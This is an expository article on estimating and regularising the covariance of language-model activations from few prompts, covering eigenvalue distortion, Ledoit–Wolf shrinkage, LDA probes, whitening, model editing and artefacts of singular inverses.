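# Shrinkage estimation of activation covariance matrices from few prompts

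## Activations, covariance matrices and the problem of few prompts

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained neural network, and for language models the data it studies are activation vectors. A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a list of numbers, called the activation vector at that layer and token position. Its length is the model's hidden dimension, d, which is the same at every layer. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports d = 4,096 for Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta.

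Many methods use the covariance matrix, which describes how those 4,096 coordinates vary together from one text to the next, and they often need its inverse as well. Researchers commonly have only a few hundred prompts to estimate the matrix from, and with so few the usual estimate has no inverse. Shrinkage, an older statistical technique, fixes this by mixing a simpler matrix into the estimate.

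A probe prompt is a text that a researcher runs through the model to record its activations. Each prompt yields one vector per token at every layer, so the researcher must decide what to keep. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, keep the vector at the last token. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) averages over all the tokens of the prompt. Either way, each prompt gives one vector, so the sample size n is the number of prompts. Keeping every token makes n much larger, but neighbouring tokens of one text are hardly independent observations.

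### A small example

Suppose a made-up model with d = 2 produces the vectors (5, 4), (−1, −2), (3, 0) and (1, 2) on four prompts. Their mean is (2, 1). Subtracting the mean, which is called centring, gives (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The covariance of the two coordinates is the average product of their centred values, (9 + 9 − 1 − 1)/4 = 4. The variance of a coordinate is its covariance with itself, which is 5 for both. The covariance matrix is a 2 × 2 grid with these variances on the diagonal and the covariance, 4, in the other two places. Some software divides by n − 1 instead of n, which only rescales the matrix. *Covariance, Whitening, and the SVD* (Feucht, 2026) works through a similar two-dimensional case with code.

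The population covariance Σ is the covariance matrix we would get from unlimited text of the same kind, and the sample covariance S is the one we compute from the n recorded vectors. For now, we treat the four vectors as the whole population, so the grid above is Σ.

The eigenvectors of a covariance matrix are perpendicular directions along which the data are uncorrelated, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its eigenvector. In the example, the direction (1, 1) has eigenvalue 9 and the direction (1, −1) has eigenvalue 1. The precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance, has the same eigenvectors, but its eigenvalues are the reciprocals, 1/9 and 1, so it gives the most weight to the direction in which the data vary least.

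Whitening is a linear map that makes the covariance of the data the identity matrix. One way to whiten is to divide by the standard deviation along each eigenvector, here 3 and 1. The four centred points then land on (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the corners of a square, with variance 1 in every direction. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) whiten activations before fitting a classifier, because an ordinary linear classifier otherwise favours high-variance directions whether or not they are relevant.

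The Mahalanobis distance is the distance from the mean after whitening, √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)), where μ is the mean. Suppose two new activations differ from the mean by (3, 3) and (3, −3). Both are an ordinary distance of 4.2 from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1.4 and 4.2, because the data vary much more along the first direction than along the second.

### What the methods need it for

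Probing trains a simple classifier to tell from the activations whether a concept is present. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) finds the classifier's direction by multiplying the mean difference δ (the mean activation with the concept minus the mean without it) by the inverse of the within-class covariance, which is the covariance of activations around their own class mean. Steering adds a vector to the activations while the model writes. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* uses within-class covariances to remove the components of that vector along which other classes vary more than the target class. Erasure removes a concept so that no linear classifier can detect it. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) whitens the activations, projects the concept out and undoes the whitening, which changes the activations as little as possible. Anomaly detection flags inputs whose activations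 lie far from the ordinary ones. One baseline in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) scores inputs by Mahalanobis distance, after adding a constant to the diagonal of the covariance so that it can be inverted.

One can probe and steer with δ alone, which takes far less data to estimate. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes a test on Llama 2-7B-Chat, another model with d = 4,096. On most datasets, the steering vector from 150 pairs of activations had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from 500 pairs. The subsets appear to come from the same 500 pairs, which would inflate the similarity somewhat, but a few hundred examples still seem to be enough to estimate a mean.

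A few prompts are not enough to estimate a covariance matrix reliably. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) compared steering by δ with steering by the LDA direction on two models, and δ did better overall. The paper's conjectured explanation is that a reliable covariance estimate would need many more samples. The comparison did not test this explanation separately, but the arithmetic supports it.

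### Why 200 vectors give no inverse

A covariance matrix is symmetric, so with d = 4,096 it has d(d + 1)/2 free entries, about 8.4 million. Two hundred activation vectors contain only 819,200 numbers, and that shortage alone would make the estimate poor. S is also singular, meaning that it has no inverse, because 200 vectors span at most 200 of the 4,096 dimensions.

The 200 centred vectors add up to zero, so any 199 of them determine the last one, and together they span at most 199 directions. No centred vector has any component in the other 3,897 dimensions, so S assigns zero variance to those dimensions. Inverting S would require dividing by those zeros. The same is true whenever n is at most d, so a model of this size needs at least 4,097 vectors for S to have an inverse. *Intention Collapse* (2026) states the general bound for hidden states: the rank of S, the number of its non-zero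 eigenvalues, is at most n − 1.

The same thing happens in the two-dimensional example. If only the first two prompts are available, (5, 4) and (−1, −2), the mean is still (2, 1) and the centred vectors are (3, 3) and (−3, −3). Every entry of S is then 9, so its eigenvalues are 18 and 0, whereas those of Σ were 9 and 1.

### Eigenvalues that are wrong without being zero

That doubling also occurs beyond this example. In 1967 Marchenko and Pastur worked out how the eigenvalues of a sample covariance behave when the dimension is not small relative to the sample size. *Computational Information Geometry for Binary Classification of High-Dimensional Random Tensors* sets out their law for independent Gaussian vectors. S converges to Σ if n grows while d stays fixed, but not if d and n grow together with the ratio c = d/n held constant. When Σ is the identity, so that every true eigenvalue is 1,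 the non-zero eigenvalues of S fill the interval from (1 − √c)² to (1 + √c)². When c exceeds 1, a fraction 1 − 1/c of the eigenvalues is zero.

With d = 4,096 and n = 200, c is 20.48 and its square root is about 4.53. The non-zero eigenvalues run from about 12 to 31, and none of the 4,096 eigenvalues is close to the true value. The table gives the same calculation for larger samples.

| Vectors (n) | n/d | Non-zero eigenvalues of S | Zero eigenvalues |
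|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.05 | 12.4 to 30.5 | 3,897 |
| 1,000 | 0.24 | 1.05 to 9.1 | 3,097 |
| 4,096 | 1 | near 0 to 4 | 1 |
| 26,600 | 6.5 | 0.37 to 1.94 | none |
| 1.6 million | 400 | 0.90 to 1.10 | none |

The first row looks as it does because a random vector with 4,096 coordinates of variance 1 has a squared length close to 4,096, and any two such vectors are nearly perpendicular. Each prompt therefore contributes roughly its own direction to S, with a variance of about 4,096/200, or 20. The total variance is right, but it is concentrated in 199 directions instead of being spread over all 4,096.

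At n/d = 6.5 the sample covariance matrix has an inverse, and software will compute it without a warning. But the covariance matrix's largest eigenvalue is about five times its smallest when the two should be equal, and the estimated precision matrix has the same ratio.

*A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices* (Ledoit and Wolf, 2004) explains why the error always goes in this direction. The first eigenvector of S is the direction of greatest variance in the sample, so its eigenvalue includes chance variation added to the true variance. The last eigenvectors are directions in which the sample happened to vary too little. Sample eigenvalues are therefore more dispersed than the true ones, with the large ones too large and the small ones too small. This holds for any Σ, not only the identity. Ledoit and Wolf also prove that the excess dispersion equals the expected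 squared error of S.

The problem goes away with enough data. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, M R and colleagues, 2026) fitted LDA probes with 280 to 600 vectors per dimension, and shrinkage left the results virtually unchanged. The vectors came from 20,000 questions with up to 32 sampled answers each, so the effective ratio was lower, but it was evidently high enough. Lee and colleagues used datasets of about 4,000 to 20,000 examples with d of roughly 4,000, so n/d was about 1 to 5. In their tests, LDA with a shrunk covariance closed about 73% of the gap between a probe that uses only δ and a well-regularised logistic regression. A researcher with 200 prompts has far less data than either group.

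### How many directions carry the variance

The identity matrix is a harsh test case because it spreads the variance evenly over all d directions, which real activations do not. Concentration is usually measured by the participation ratio, the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. It equals d when all eigenvalues are equal and 1 when one direction has all the variance. For the eigenvalues 9 and 1, it is 100/82, or about 1.22. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) describes it as the number of equally active dimensions that would give the same spectrum, and traces the measure to physics and the study of neural populations. It makes sense only for centred activations. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) points out that, for text embeddings, the mean direction otherwise dominates the spectrum.

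Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, measured the ratio on 20,000 token positions of encyclopedia text. At the final layer it was 1.4 for GPT-2 small (d = 768), 19 for Qwen2.5-7B (d = 3,584) and 113 for Pythia-70m (d = 512). At a middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B it was only 1.02, which means nearly all the variance lay along one line. This pattern goes with outlier dimensions, which are coordinates whose activations are far larger or more variable than the rest.

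A participation ratio computed from few prompts is an unreliable estimate of the true one because it cannot exceed the rank of S. If Σ were the identity with d = 4,096, the true ratio would be 4,096, but a sample of 200 would give about 190.

The largest error that S makes in any direction is much smaller, relative to the top eigenvalue of Σ, when the variance is concentrated in a few directions. Koltchinskii and Lounici (2014), in *Concentration Inequalities and Moment Bounds for Sample Covariance Operators*, showed that for Gaussian data the expected value of this relative error is of the order of √(r/n) or r/n, whichever is greater. Here r is the effective rank, the sum of the eigenvalues of Σ divided by the largest one. The formula does not include the dimension d. The effective rank is never larger than the participation ratio and never smaller than its square root, so a participation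 ratio of 19 puts r between 4.4 and 19. With 200 prompts, the expected error is then roughly 15 to 30% of the top eigenvalue, up to a constant factor that the theorem does not specify. If Σ is the identity, r is 4,096 and the error is many times the top eigenvalue.

So 200 prompts can be plenty for finding the few directions in which activations vary most. But the bound is relative to the largest eigenvalue. If that eigenvalue is 1,000, an error of 150 counts as small, even in a direction whose true variance is only 1. Inverting the covariance matrix gives these low-variance directions the most weight, and there are thousands of them, so d matters as well as r.

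One cannot simply discard the low-variance directions either. Quemy found that the top two directions in GPT-2 small carry 90% of the final-layer variance, yet removing the variation along them does not worsen next-token prediction. Keeping only the top 32 directions raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 29 to 269. Next-token prediction is more demanding than detecting one concept, so these results do not show how many of the low-variance directions a probe needs. But Lee and colleagues found that the mean difference between true and hallucinated answers accounts for less than 3% of the total variance, and that removing it reduces detection to chance.

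### The idea of shrinkage

In 1956 the statistician Charles Stein proved that the ordinary sample mean is not the best estimate of a vector with three or more coordinates. Pulling it toward a fixed point introduces a bias but reduces its variation between samples enough to lower the total squared error. In 1975 Stein proposed an estimator for covariance matrices, which Ledoit and Wolf still regarded as the benchmark in *Optimal estimation of a large-dimensional covariance matrix under Stein's loss* (2018). The simplest shrinkage estimator for covariances, from Ledoit and Wolf's 2004 paper, replaces S by (1 − ρ)S + ρT. The target T is the identity matrix times the average eigenvalue, and they estimate the intensity ρ, between 0 and 1, from the data. Some mixture has a smaller expected squared error than either S, which is correct on average but varies a lot between samples, or T, which is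 biased but more stable. Every eigenvalue moves toward the average by the fraction ρ, so the zeros become positive and the matrix can be inverted. In the two-prompt example, where S had eigenvalues 18 and 0, an intensity of one half gives 13.5 and 4.5. The true values were 9 and 1, so the sum of squared errors drops from 82 to 32.5. The eigenvectors don't change, however, and in the 3,897 dimensions where 200 prompts show no variation, the shrunk matrix has the same variance in every direction, a value that comes entirely from the target.

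## Choosing which covariance to estimate and from what text

A researcher with 200 labelled prompts usually has almost unlimited unlabelled text. Labels are necessary for estimating the class means but often not the covariance, and in those cases there is little reason to estimate the covariance from only 200 vectors. The method determines whether other text is suitable, because papers use "covariance" for at least three different matrices.

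### Total, within-class and uncentred

The total covariance V is the average of (x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ over all activations x, where μ is their overall mean. (This product is the matrix of all pairwise products of the coordinates of x − μ.) The within-class covariance W subtracts each activation's class mean instead of μ, so it leaves out the gap between the class means. The uncentred second moment M is the average of xxᵀ.

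The four vectors of the earlier example, (5, 4), (−1, −2), (3, 0) and (1, 2), can serve as activations without some concept. If the concept shifts each of them by δ = (2, 0), the activations with the concept are four more vectors with mean (4, 1). Both classes have the same spread, so W has variances of 5 and 5 and a covariance of 4, as before. The mean of all eight vectors is (3, 1), and the gap between the classes raises the first variance in V from 5 to 6. M has diagonal entries of 15 and 6 and an off-diagonal entry of 7, because it also includes the products of the mean's coordinates.

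If a share p of the activations has the concept and q = 1 − p does not, then the total covariance is V = W + pq δδᵀ, where W is the within-class covariance and δ is the difference between the two class means. The uncentered second moment is M = V + μμᵀ, where μ is the overall mean. *Contrastive Pessimistic Likelihood Estimation for Semi-Supervised Classification* (2015) gives the first relation for any number of classes, with the covariance of the class means in place of pq δδᵀ.

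LDA uses W as its covariance. Bhandari and colleagues model each class as a Gaussian with its own mean and a covariance that both classes share, so the quadratic terms cancel and the log-odds of the concept are linear in the activation, with weights W⁻¹δ. The mass-mean probe scores activations along δ, and *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) notes that the variant of this probe with an inverse covariance is equivalent to LDA.

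*LEACE* whitens with V and uses the labels only through the cross-covariance between the activations and the label. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) shows that this cross-covariance is pq δ for a yes-or-no concept. Its steering method, which turns one concept into another, also whitens with V. A Mahalanobis anomaly detector needs the covariance of ordinary inputs around their mean, which is V if the sample contains no anomalies.

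Model editing uses M. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced ROME, which changes one fact in a model by editing a single weight matrix. The inputs to that matrix, called keys, are activations inside a layer and typically have 4d coordinates. If the edit adds a matrix E to the weights, the output for key k changes by Ek, and the average squared size of that change depends on the average of kkᵀ. Subtracting the mean would be wrong here because an edit that disturbs the mean key disturbs every output.

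### Why the covariance does not need labels

The Sherman–Morrison identity gives the inverse of a matrix after adding a multiple of one outer product:

(A + c uuᵀ)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ − c A⁻¹uuᵀA⁻¹ / (1 + c uᵀA⁻¹u)

Put A = W, u = δ and c = pq, so that the left side is V⁻¹, and multiply both sides by δ. With D² = δᵀW⁻¹δ, the squared Mahalanobis distance between the class means, the result is

V⁻¹δ = W⁻¹δ − W⁻¹δ · pqD² / (1 + pqD²) = W⁻¹δ / (1 + pqD²).

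W⁻¹δ and V⁻¹δ therefore point in the same direction and differ only in length. A probe with a fitted threshold gives the same classifications with either, although its log-odds need rescaling. In the example, W⁻¹δ is (10/9, −8/9) and V⁻¹δ is (10/14, −8/14), both along (5, −4). The uncentred matrix M need not give the same direction, and here M⁻¹δ points along (6, −7), about 11 degrees away.

The argument also works after regularisation. Adding the same ridge λ to the diagonals of V and W doesn't change their difference, pq δδᵀ, so the directions still agree. Shrinking each matrix toward its own average eigenvalue gives very slightly different directions, because V has a larger average eigenvalue than W. The discrepancy hardly matters when the mean difference accounts for as little of the total variance as Lee and colleagues found. With more than two classes, the discriminant directions still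 span the same space. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), a study of arithmetic in language models, regularises the total scatter in its LDA. It uses Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage when there are fewer than ten samples per dimension, and otherwise adds a ten-thousandth of the mean eigenvalue to the diagonal.

If both classes have the same covariance, the shares p and q affect only the length, so the mixture of classes need not match exactly. If the covariances differ, W is their average weighted by p and q, so it changes with the mixture.

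### An error in δ spoils the equivalence

The identity requires the δ multiplied by V⁻¹ to be the same δ that is inside V, as it is when both come from the same labelled sample. It fails if V comes from a large unlabelled sample and δ from 200 labelled prompts, because the estimate of δ then contains an error that is not in V. V has extra variance along the true δ, so its inverse scales down the true part of the estimate by a factor of 1 + pqD² and leaves most of the error at full size.

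The choice between V and W can matter a lot. Suppose d = 4,096, both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, their means are a Mahalanobis distance of 4 apart, and we know V and W exactly. With the true δ, a probe would classify 98% of activations correctly. With a δ estimated from 100 prompts per class, the direction from W gives about 79%, because whitening gives the errors in all 4,096 dimensions equal weight. The direction from V gives only about 57% if half of the unlabelled texts contain the concept. If 1% of them contain it, pqD² is only 0.16 and the accuracy is about 76%.

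So for a probe, it is safer to take the unlabelled activations from text in which the concept is rare. Another remedy is to correct the class estimates. *Implicitly Constrained Semi-Supervised Linear Discriminant Analysis* (2014) describes a method that estimates the overall mean and covariance from labelled and unlabelled data together. The class means and within-class covariance estimated from the labelled data alone generally don't match these better estimates, so the method adjusts the class estimates until they do.

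### What general text costs

Unlabelled activations are quick to collect. Gaintseva and colleagues estimated V from 50,000 samples of broad prompts unrelated to the concepts they steered. This took under 30 minutes for Qwen2.5-14B, and they reused this matrix for every concept. For each new concept they needed only the cross-covariance, which takes about a minute to compute from 1,000 prompts on one H100 GPU. Estimating V also takes little memory, because they used Welford's algorithm, which updates a running mean and a running d × d matrix with each batch without storing the activations. With d = 4,096, that matrix takes about 67 megabytes per layer in single precision.

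So a small n is often avoidable. But general text may vary differently from the text the method will be used on, and a larger sample does not remove the resulting bias. In the two-dimensional example, suppose that general text has the right variances, 5 and 5, but no correlation between the coordinates. Multiplying δ by the inverse of this covariance leaves it pointing along (2, 0), where the class means are 0.89 standard deviations apart, compared with 1.49 along the correct direction, (5, −4).

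How much this matters depends on the purpose. A probe has to work across the variation among the inputs it will classify, and encyclopedia articles may represent that variation poorly. An editing or steering method is supposed to leave everything else in the model unchanged, so broad text may be exactly the right population.

### Where few examples are all there is

Some covariance estimates need labelled text. *MANCE* (2026) notes that a non-linear probe can still find a concept after LEACE has made the class means equal, because the classes may vary by different amounts along some directions. Finding those directions requires Σ₊ − Σ₋, the covariance with the concept minus the covariance without it. Unlabelled text gives only a weighted sum of the two, so the method uses about 7,000 labelled examples. It keeps only the top two eigenvectors of the difference, on the grounds that the later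 ones describe noise.

Rare behaviours raise the same problem. If a model has shown some behaviour in 30 transcripts, we can estimate an LDA probe's shared covariance from ordinary text, but that text doesn't show how activations vary among instances of the behaviour. Another option is a probe that uses no covariance, such as the cosine probe in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, which compares an activation's similarity to the two class means. The paper leaves a direct test of LDA to future work.

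Using a fixed token position also limits the number of activation vectors available. Gaintseva and colleagues compute their steering vectors from the last token of the prompt, after the tokens of the chat template. An encyclopedia article yields hundreds of activation vectors, but none at that position. Any instruction can go into the template, so running more prompts provides more vectors, one per prompt. This doesn't work when the position occurs only in scarce text, such as the end of an answer to one particular set of exam questions.

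A short word list gives only a few activation vectors. The twelve month names give twelve, which span at most eleven dimensions after centring. Putting each name into many sentences produces more vectors, but much of the added variation comes from the sentences, so the covariance matrix no longer describes only how the months differ.

Few-shot classification combines many classes with very few examples of each. *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (2026) tests language-model embeddings on tasks including one with 77 kinds of banking request. Its LDA baseline subtracts each class mean, pools the residuals of all classes and shrinks their covariance once. Some software instead shrinks each class's covariance separately, which, according to the paper, breaks down with two examples per class.

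This is because the Ledoit–Wolf method sets the intensity by how much the outer products of the centred vectors differ from one another. Bhandari and colleagues, like the scikit-learn library, compute the intensity separately for each class. If a class has only two examples, their residuals are a and −a, which have the same outer product. The estimated sampling noise is then zero, and so is the intensity, even though shrinkage is most needed in this case. Bhandari and colleagues had thousands of examples per class, so this did not affect them. With two examples in each of 77 classes, pooling gives residuals in up to 77 different directions, which is enough for shrinkage to work.

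### How many vectors were enough

Gaintseva and colleagues estimated the matrix V for Llama-2-7B from 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 prompts. For each number, they steered the model at several strengths and measured how far the target concept replaced the original one and how much the model's answers changed on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. The results changed little beyond 5,000 prompts, but they used 50,000 in their main experiments to keep V stable across models, layers and concepts.

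If each prompt supplies only its last token, 5,000 prompts give 1.2 vectors per dimension. The paper's covariance algorithm also accepts whole sequences, which would raise this ratio. At 1.2, the Marchenko–Pastur law puts the eigenvalues of S between 0.01 and 3.6 when all the true ones are 1, so the estimate would still be poor. The plateau shows that these two measures were no longer affected by the errors in V, but it doesn't show that V was accurate. A method that relies more on the low-variance directions could need far more data.

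Model editing began with much larger samples. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* reports 100,000 key vectors from randomly chosen Wikipedia articles, counting every token. Keys in GPT-2 XL have 6,400 dimensions, so this is about 16 vectors per dimension. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives a far higher figure of about 44 million vectors per edited layer for MEMIT, the successor of ROME that edits many facts at once. The two figures would agree if the 100,000 samples were texts of about 440 tokens each, but the earlier paper clearly describes vectors. Computing the 44 million vectors on a single GPU takes about 36 hours for GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 40 hours for Llama-2-7B.

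Gupta and colleagues asked how much of this is necessary. The matrix that MEMIT inverts is a weighted sum of outer products, one for each key whose output should stay the same and one for each edited fact. If the keys have k coordinates, the sum is invertible only if it includes k linearly independent vectors. A single edit supplies one, so at least k − 1 keys must come from ordinary text. Gupta and colleagues then ran the method with the number of these keys set to different multiples of k and measured the editing score, which combines whether the new fact replaces the old one, whether it does so in paraphrases, and whether neighbouring facts stay unchanged. Random guessing would score about 50.

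| Model | Coordinates per key (k) | n = k | n = 2k | n = 3k | n = 10k | 44 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 6,400 | 50.0 | 84.0 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 83.6 |
| GPT-J | 16,384 | 50.4 | 85.5 | 88.0 | 88.7 | 90.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | about 11,000 | 53.4 | 65.0 | 73.5 | 83.8 | 79.0 |

The scores are for MEMIT with one edit at a time. For GPT-J with 44 million vectors, the score shown here is 90.9, the harmonic mean of the three component scores, although the paper prints 86.3.

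At the theoretical minimum, editing fails completely on all three models. This is expected because the smallest eigenvalues are close to zero when n is about equal to the dimension. Doubling the sample recovers most of the performance on the two GPT models. On Llama-2-7B it leaves a loss of 14 points, and the matrix sometimes had no inverse at low multiples. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to strong correlation among the recorded vectors, and added a small regularisation term for batches of fewer than ten edits. They did not test how much a well-chosen shrinkage intensity could reduce the number of vectors needed.

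For two of the models, a covariance estimated from ten times the minimum number of vectors scored higher than one estimated from 44 million, so the editing score, like the steering results, doesn't directly measure the covariance's accuracy. Gupta and colleagues recommend a factor of ten, which is less than 0.4% of the original sample. For activations with d = 4,096, the same factor gives about 41,000 vectors, which would take 41,000 prompts at one vector each or, if dependent tokens are acceptable, about a hundred encyclopedia texts.

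## What goes wrong when a singular covariance is inverted anyway

Numerical software offers two substitutes for the inverse of a singular covariance matrix. The pseudo-inverse, written S⁺, takes the reciprocal of every non-zero eigenvalue and leaves the zeros at zero, so it ignores any direction in which the sample did not vary. The other method adds a tiny ridge λ to the diagonal before inverting, which gives those directions a very large weight, 1/λ. Neither method raises an error, and with few prompts both produce patterns that come from the arithmetic and would appear for any model.

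### Whitened points that are all equally far apart

Suppose we whiten n linearly independent activation vectors, with n at most d, using the pseudo-inverse of their own covariance. Pires and Branco (2019), in *High dimensionality*, proved that the squared distance between every pair of whitened vectors is then 2(n − 1), whatever the data.

The proof is short. Put the centred vectors in the rows of an n × d matrix X, so that S = XᵀX/(n − 1). (Dividing by n instead would make the distance 2n.) The inner products of the whitened points are the entries of

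X S⁺ Xᵀ = (n − 1) X (XᵀX)⁺ Xᵀ = (n − 1) P,

where P is the orthogonal projection onto the space spanned by the columns of X. Centring makes each column sum to zero. The lists of n numbers that sum to zero form a space of dimension n − 1, and X has rank n − 1, so its columns span that whole space. Projecting onto it just means subtracting the average, so P has 1 − 1/n on its diagonal and −1/n everywhere else. The squared distance between any two points is therefore

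(n − 1) · [2(1 − 1/n) + 2/n] = 2(n − 1).

The result also holds for n = d + 1, so three vectors from the two-dimensional example are enough to check it. The squared distances between (5, 4), (−1, −2) and (3, 0) are 72, 20 and 20 before whitening, and all three are 4 afterwards.

With 200 prompts, every pair of whitened points is at a squared distance of 398. The points are therefore the corners of a regular simplex, the higher-dimensional counterpart of the equilateral triangle and the regular tetrahedron. Whitening has removed any clusters or outliers in the activations, and the even spacing of the points reflects only the sample size.

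Looking at projections doesn't help. Pires and Branco also proved that n points in at least n − 1 dimensions can be projected onto two dimensions to match any arrangement we like, up to stretching and shearing. One projection of the whitened activations of the twelve month names puts them on a circle in calendar order, and another puts them on a circle in alphabetical order.

Methods that search for revealing projections can give badly wrong results when the covariance is singular. Pires and Branco simulated 500 Gaussian data sets modelled on a cancer study with 2,000 gene measurements per tissue sample. They ran five outlier detectors that should each flag 2.5% of points, or an average of one in a group of 40 samples. In a group of that size, two of the detectors flagged medians of 12 and 17. With only five randomly chosen genes, the same two each flagged a median of 2.

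The distortion begins well before n falls to d. In a sample of n vectors, no whitened point can have a squared distance from the mean above (n − 1)²/n, and the average squared distance is d/(n − 1) of that maximum. With twice as many vectors as dimensions, the average is already about half the maximum.

Shrinkage makes the matrix invertible but restores the differences in distance between points only if the intensity ρ is high. If m is the average eigenvalue of S, whitening with the shrunk matrix turns a sample variance s into s/((1 − ρ)s + ρm). With 200 vectors and d = 4,096, the non-zero eigenvalues average about 20m. At ρ = 0.1, variances of 5m and 200m become 1.09 and 1.11, so the points are still almost equally far apart. At ρ = 0.9, they become 3.6 and 9.6. The theorem applies only to points whitened with their own covariance, so estimating the matrix from a large body of other text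 avoids the problem.

### Training scores that take only two values

LDA fails in a related way. With 100 prompts that contain a concept and 100 that don't, the deviations of the activations from their class means span at most 198 dimensions, so the within-class covariance W is singular. Split the mean difference δ into a part inside that span and a part perpendicular to it, δ⊥. If W has eigenvectors uᵢ with positive eigenvalues wᵢ, then

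λ(W + λI)⁻¹δ = Σ λ/(wᵢ + λ) · (uᵢᵀδ) uᵢ + δ⊥.

The factor λ on the left changes only the length of the vector. As the ridge goes to zero, every term in the sum vanishes and only δ⊥ remains. Chang, Ahn and Jung (2021) build their analysis on this decomposition in *Double data piling leads to perfect classification*.

Each training example is its class mean plus a deviation, and every deviation is perpendicular to δ⊥. All 100 examples with the concept therefore get the same score, and so do all 100 without it. The gap between the two scores is the squared length of δ⊥, which is positive whenever the 200 vectors are linearly independent. A threshold between the two scores then classifies the training set perfectly. This holds whatever the labels mean, so labels assigned by coin flips would also give 100% training accuracy.

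Ahn and Marron (2010) studied this direction in *The maximal data piling direction for discrimination*. Of the many directions that collapse each class to a single point, δ⊥ leaves the two points furthest apart.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose we have (5, 4) and (−1, −2) without the concept, and the same two vectors shifted by δ = (2, 0) with it. All deviations lie along (1, 1), so δ⊥ is (1, −1). The scores along δ⊥ are 1 for both vectors without the concept and 3 for both vectors with it, so the training accuracy is 100%. In the population, the variance along this direction is 1 and the class means are only 1.41 apart, so for Gaussian activations the accuracy on new examples would be about 76%, compared with 77% for the best possible direction. The direction is therefore nearly ideal here, and only the training accuracy is misleading.

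High-dimensional theory also has cases where a good direction can be recovered. Chang and colleagues let d grow with n fixed, and assume that a few eigenvalues of Σ grow in proportion to d and that the mean difference is spread over almost all coordinates. New examples then collapse to two points along a direction computed from the training data alone with a negative ridge, though not along δ⊥, and classification becomes perfect in the limit. The negative ridge subtracts the excess from the leading sample eigenvalues, which are too large. How close 200 prompts in 4,096 dimensions come to that limit depends on whether activations meet those assumptions.

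The pseudo-inverse of W has the opposite effect. W⁺δ lies in the span of the deviations, so it discards δ⊥. With true inverses, or with the same ridge added to both, W and the total covariance V give the same direction, which is why estimating the covariance did not require labels. With pseudo-inverses, they give perpendicular directions. Because Wδ⊥ = 0 and V = W + pq δδᵀ, Vδ⊥ is a multiple of δ, so V⁺δ points along δ⊥. *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (2017) notes that the formula for Ahn and Marron's direction coincides with ordinary LDA when d is below n − 1, so the same line of code can stop computing the LDA direction as the sample shrinks.

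### Balanced few-shot samples

Few-shot evaluations usually draw exactly k labelled examples from each of L classes. *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* shows what a pseudo-inverse does to a family of seven discriminant methods under this protocol. The methods write every direction as a weighted sum of training examples, so their matrices are n × n, with n = kL. In this form, the within-class matrix subtracts each class's mean and divides by L. Its eigenvalues are 0 (L times) and 1/L (n − L times) for any embeddings. The differences between class means lie entirely in the eigenspace with eigenvalue 0, which the pseudo-inverse leaves out.

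One of the methods ranks directions by the ratio of total to within-class variance. On the banking requests, with 77 classes and five examples of each, all 308 of its non-zero eigenvalues equal 77, so the ranking is arbitrary. Another method uses the ratio of between-class to within-class variance, and on the same data its matrix is exactly zero. The software still returns eigenvectors for both, but rounding errors determine which ones. Using 16, 8 or 1 processor threads changes the order of the additions. Across the paper's datasets and embedding models, this alone changed test accuracy by up to 12 percentage points for the first method and 57 for the second. With a ridge, the accuracies were the same for every number of threads.

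An early version of the code included a small ridge, and three of the methods then gave identical accuracies. A vanishing ridge should produce this result, since the leading directions all converge to the space where the within-class variance is zero. The result looked like a fault, though, so a pseudo-inverse replaced the ridge. A ridge chosen by cross-validation on the labelled examples outperformed the best of the seven original methods in 45 of 48 combinations of dataset, embedding model and k.

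Shrinkage LDA also avoids the degeneracy, except in the case described earlier, where the software shrinks each class's covariance separately, using two examples per class, and the shrinkage intensity is zero. With 77 classes, the averaged covariance then has rank at most 77, so with d = 4,096 the researcher is still inverting a singular matrix even with shrinkage turned on.

### The dispute over concept geometry

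In one well-known case, the reported geometry turned out to be partly an artefact even though the covariance had been shrunk. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) studied how models represent hierarchies such as animal, mammal and dog, using unembedding vectors rather than activations. A language model has one unembedding vector for each token in its vocabulary, and a token's score as the possible next token is the inner product of its unembedding vector with the final activation. Gemma-2B, the main model in the paper, has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and d = 2,048.

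The method uses two kinds of covariance matrix. The first is the covariance of the unembeddings over the whole vocabulary, which the method uses to whiten them. The vocabulary has 125 vectors per dimension, so this matrix needs no shrinkage and the equal-distance theorem does not apply. The second is the covariance of the whitened vectors for each concept's list of words, taken from WordNet, a dictionary organised as a hierarchy. Park and colleagues used 593 noun and 364 verb concepts with at least 50 words each. If the whitened vectors on a list have mean a and covariance C, the concept's vector points along C⁻¹a and has the length of a's projection onto that direction. Most lists have far fewer than 2,048 words, so the sample version of C would be singular, and the paper estimates C by Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage.

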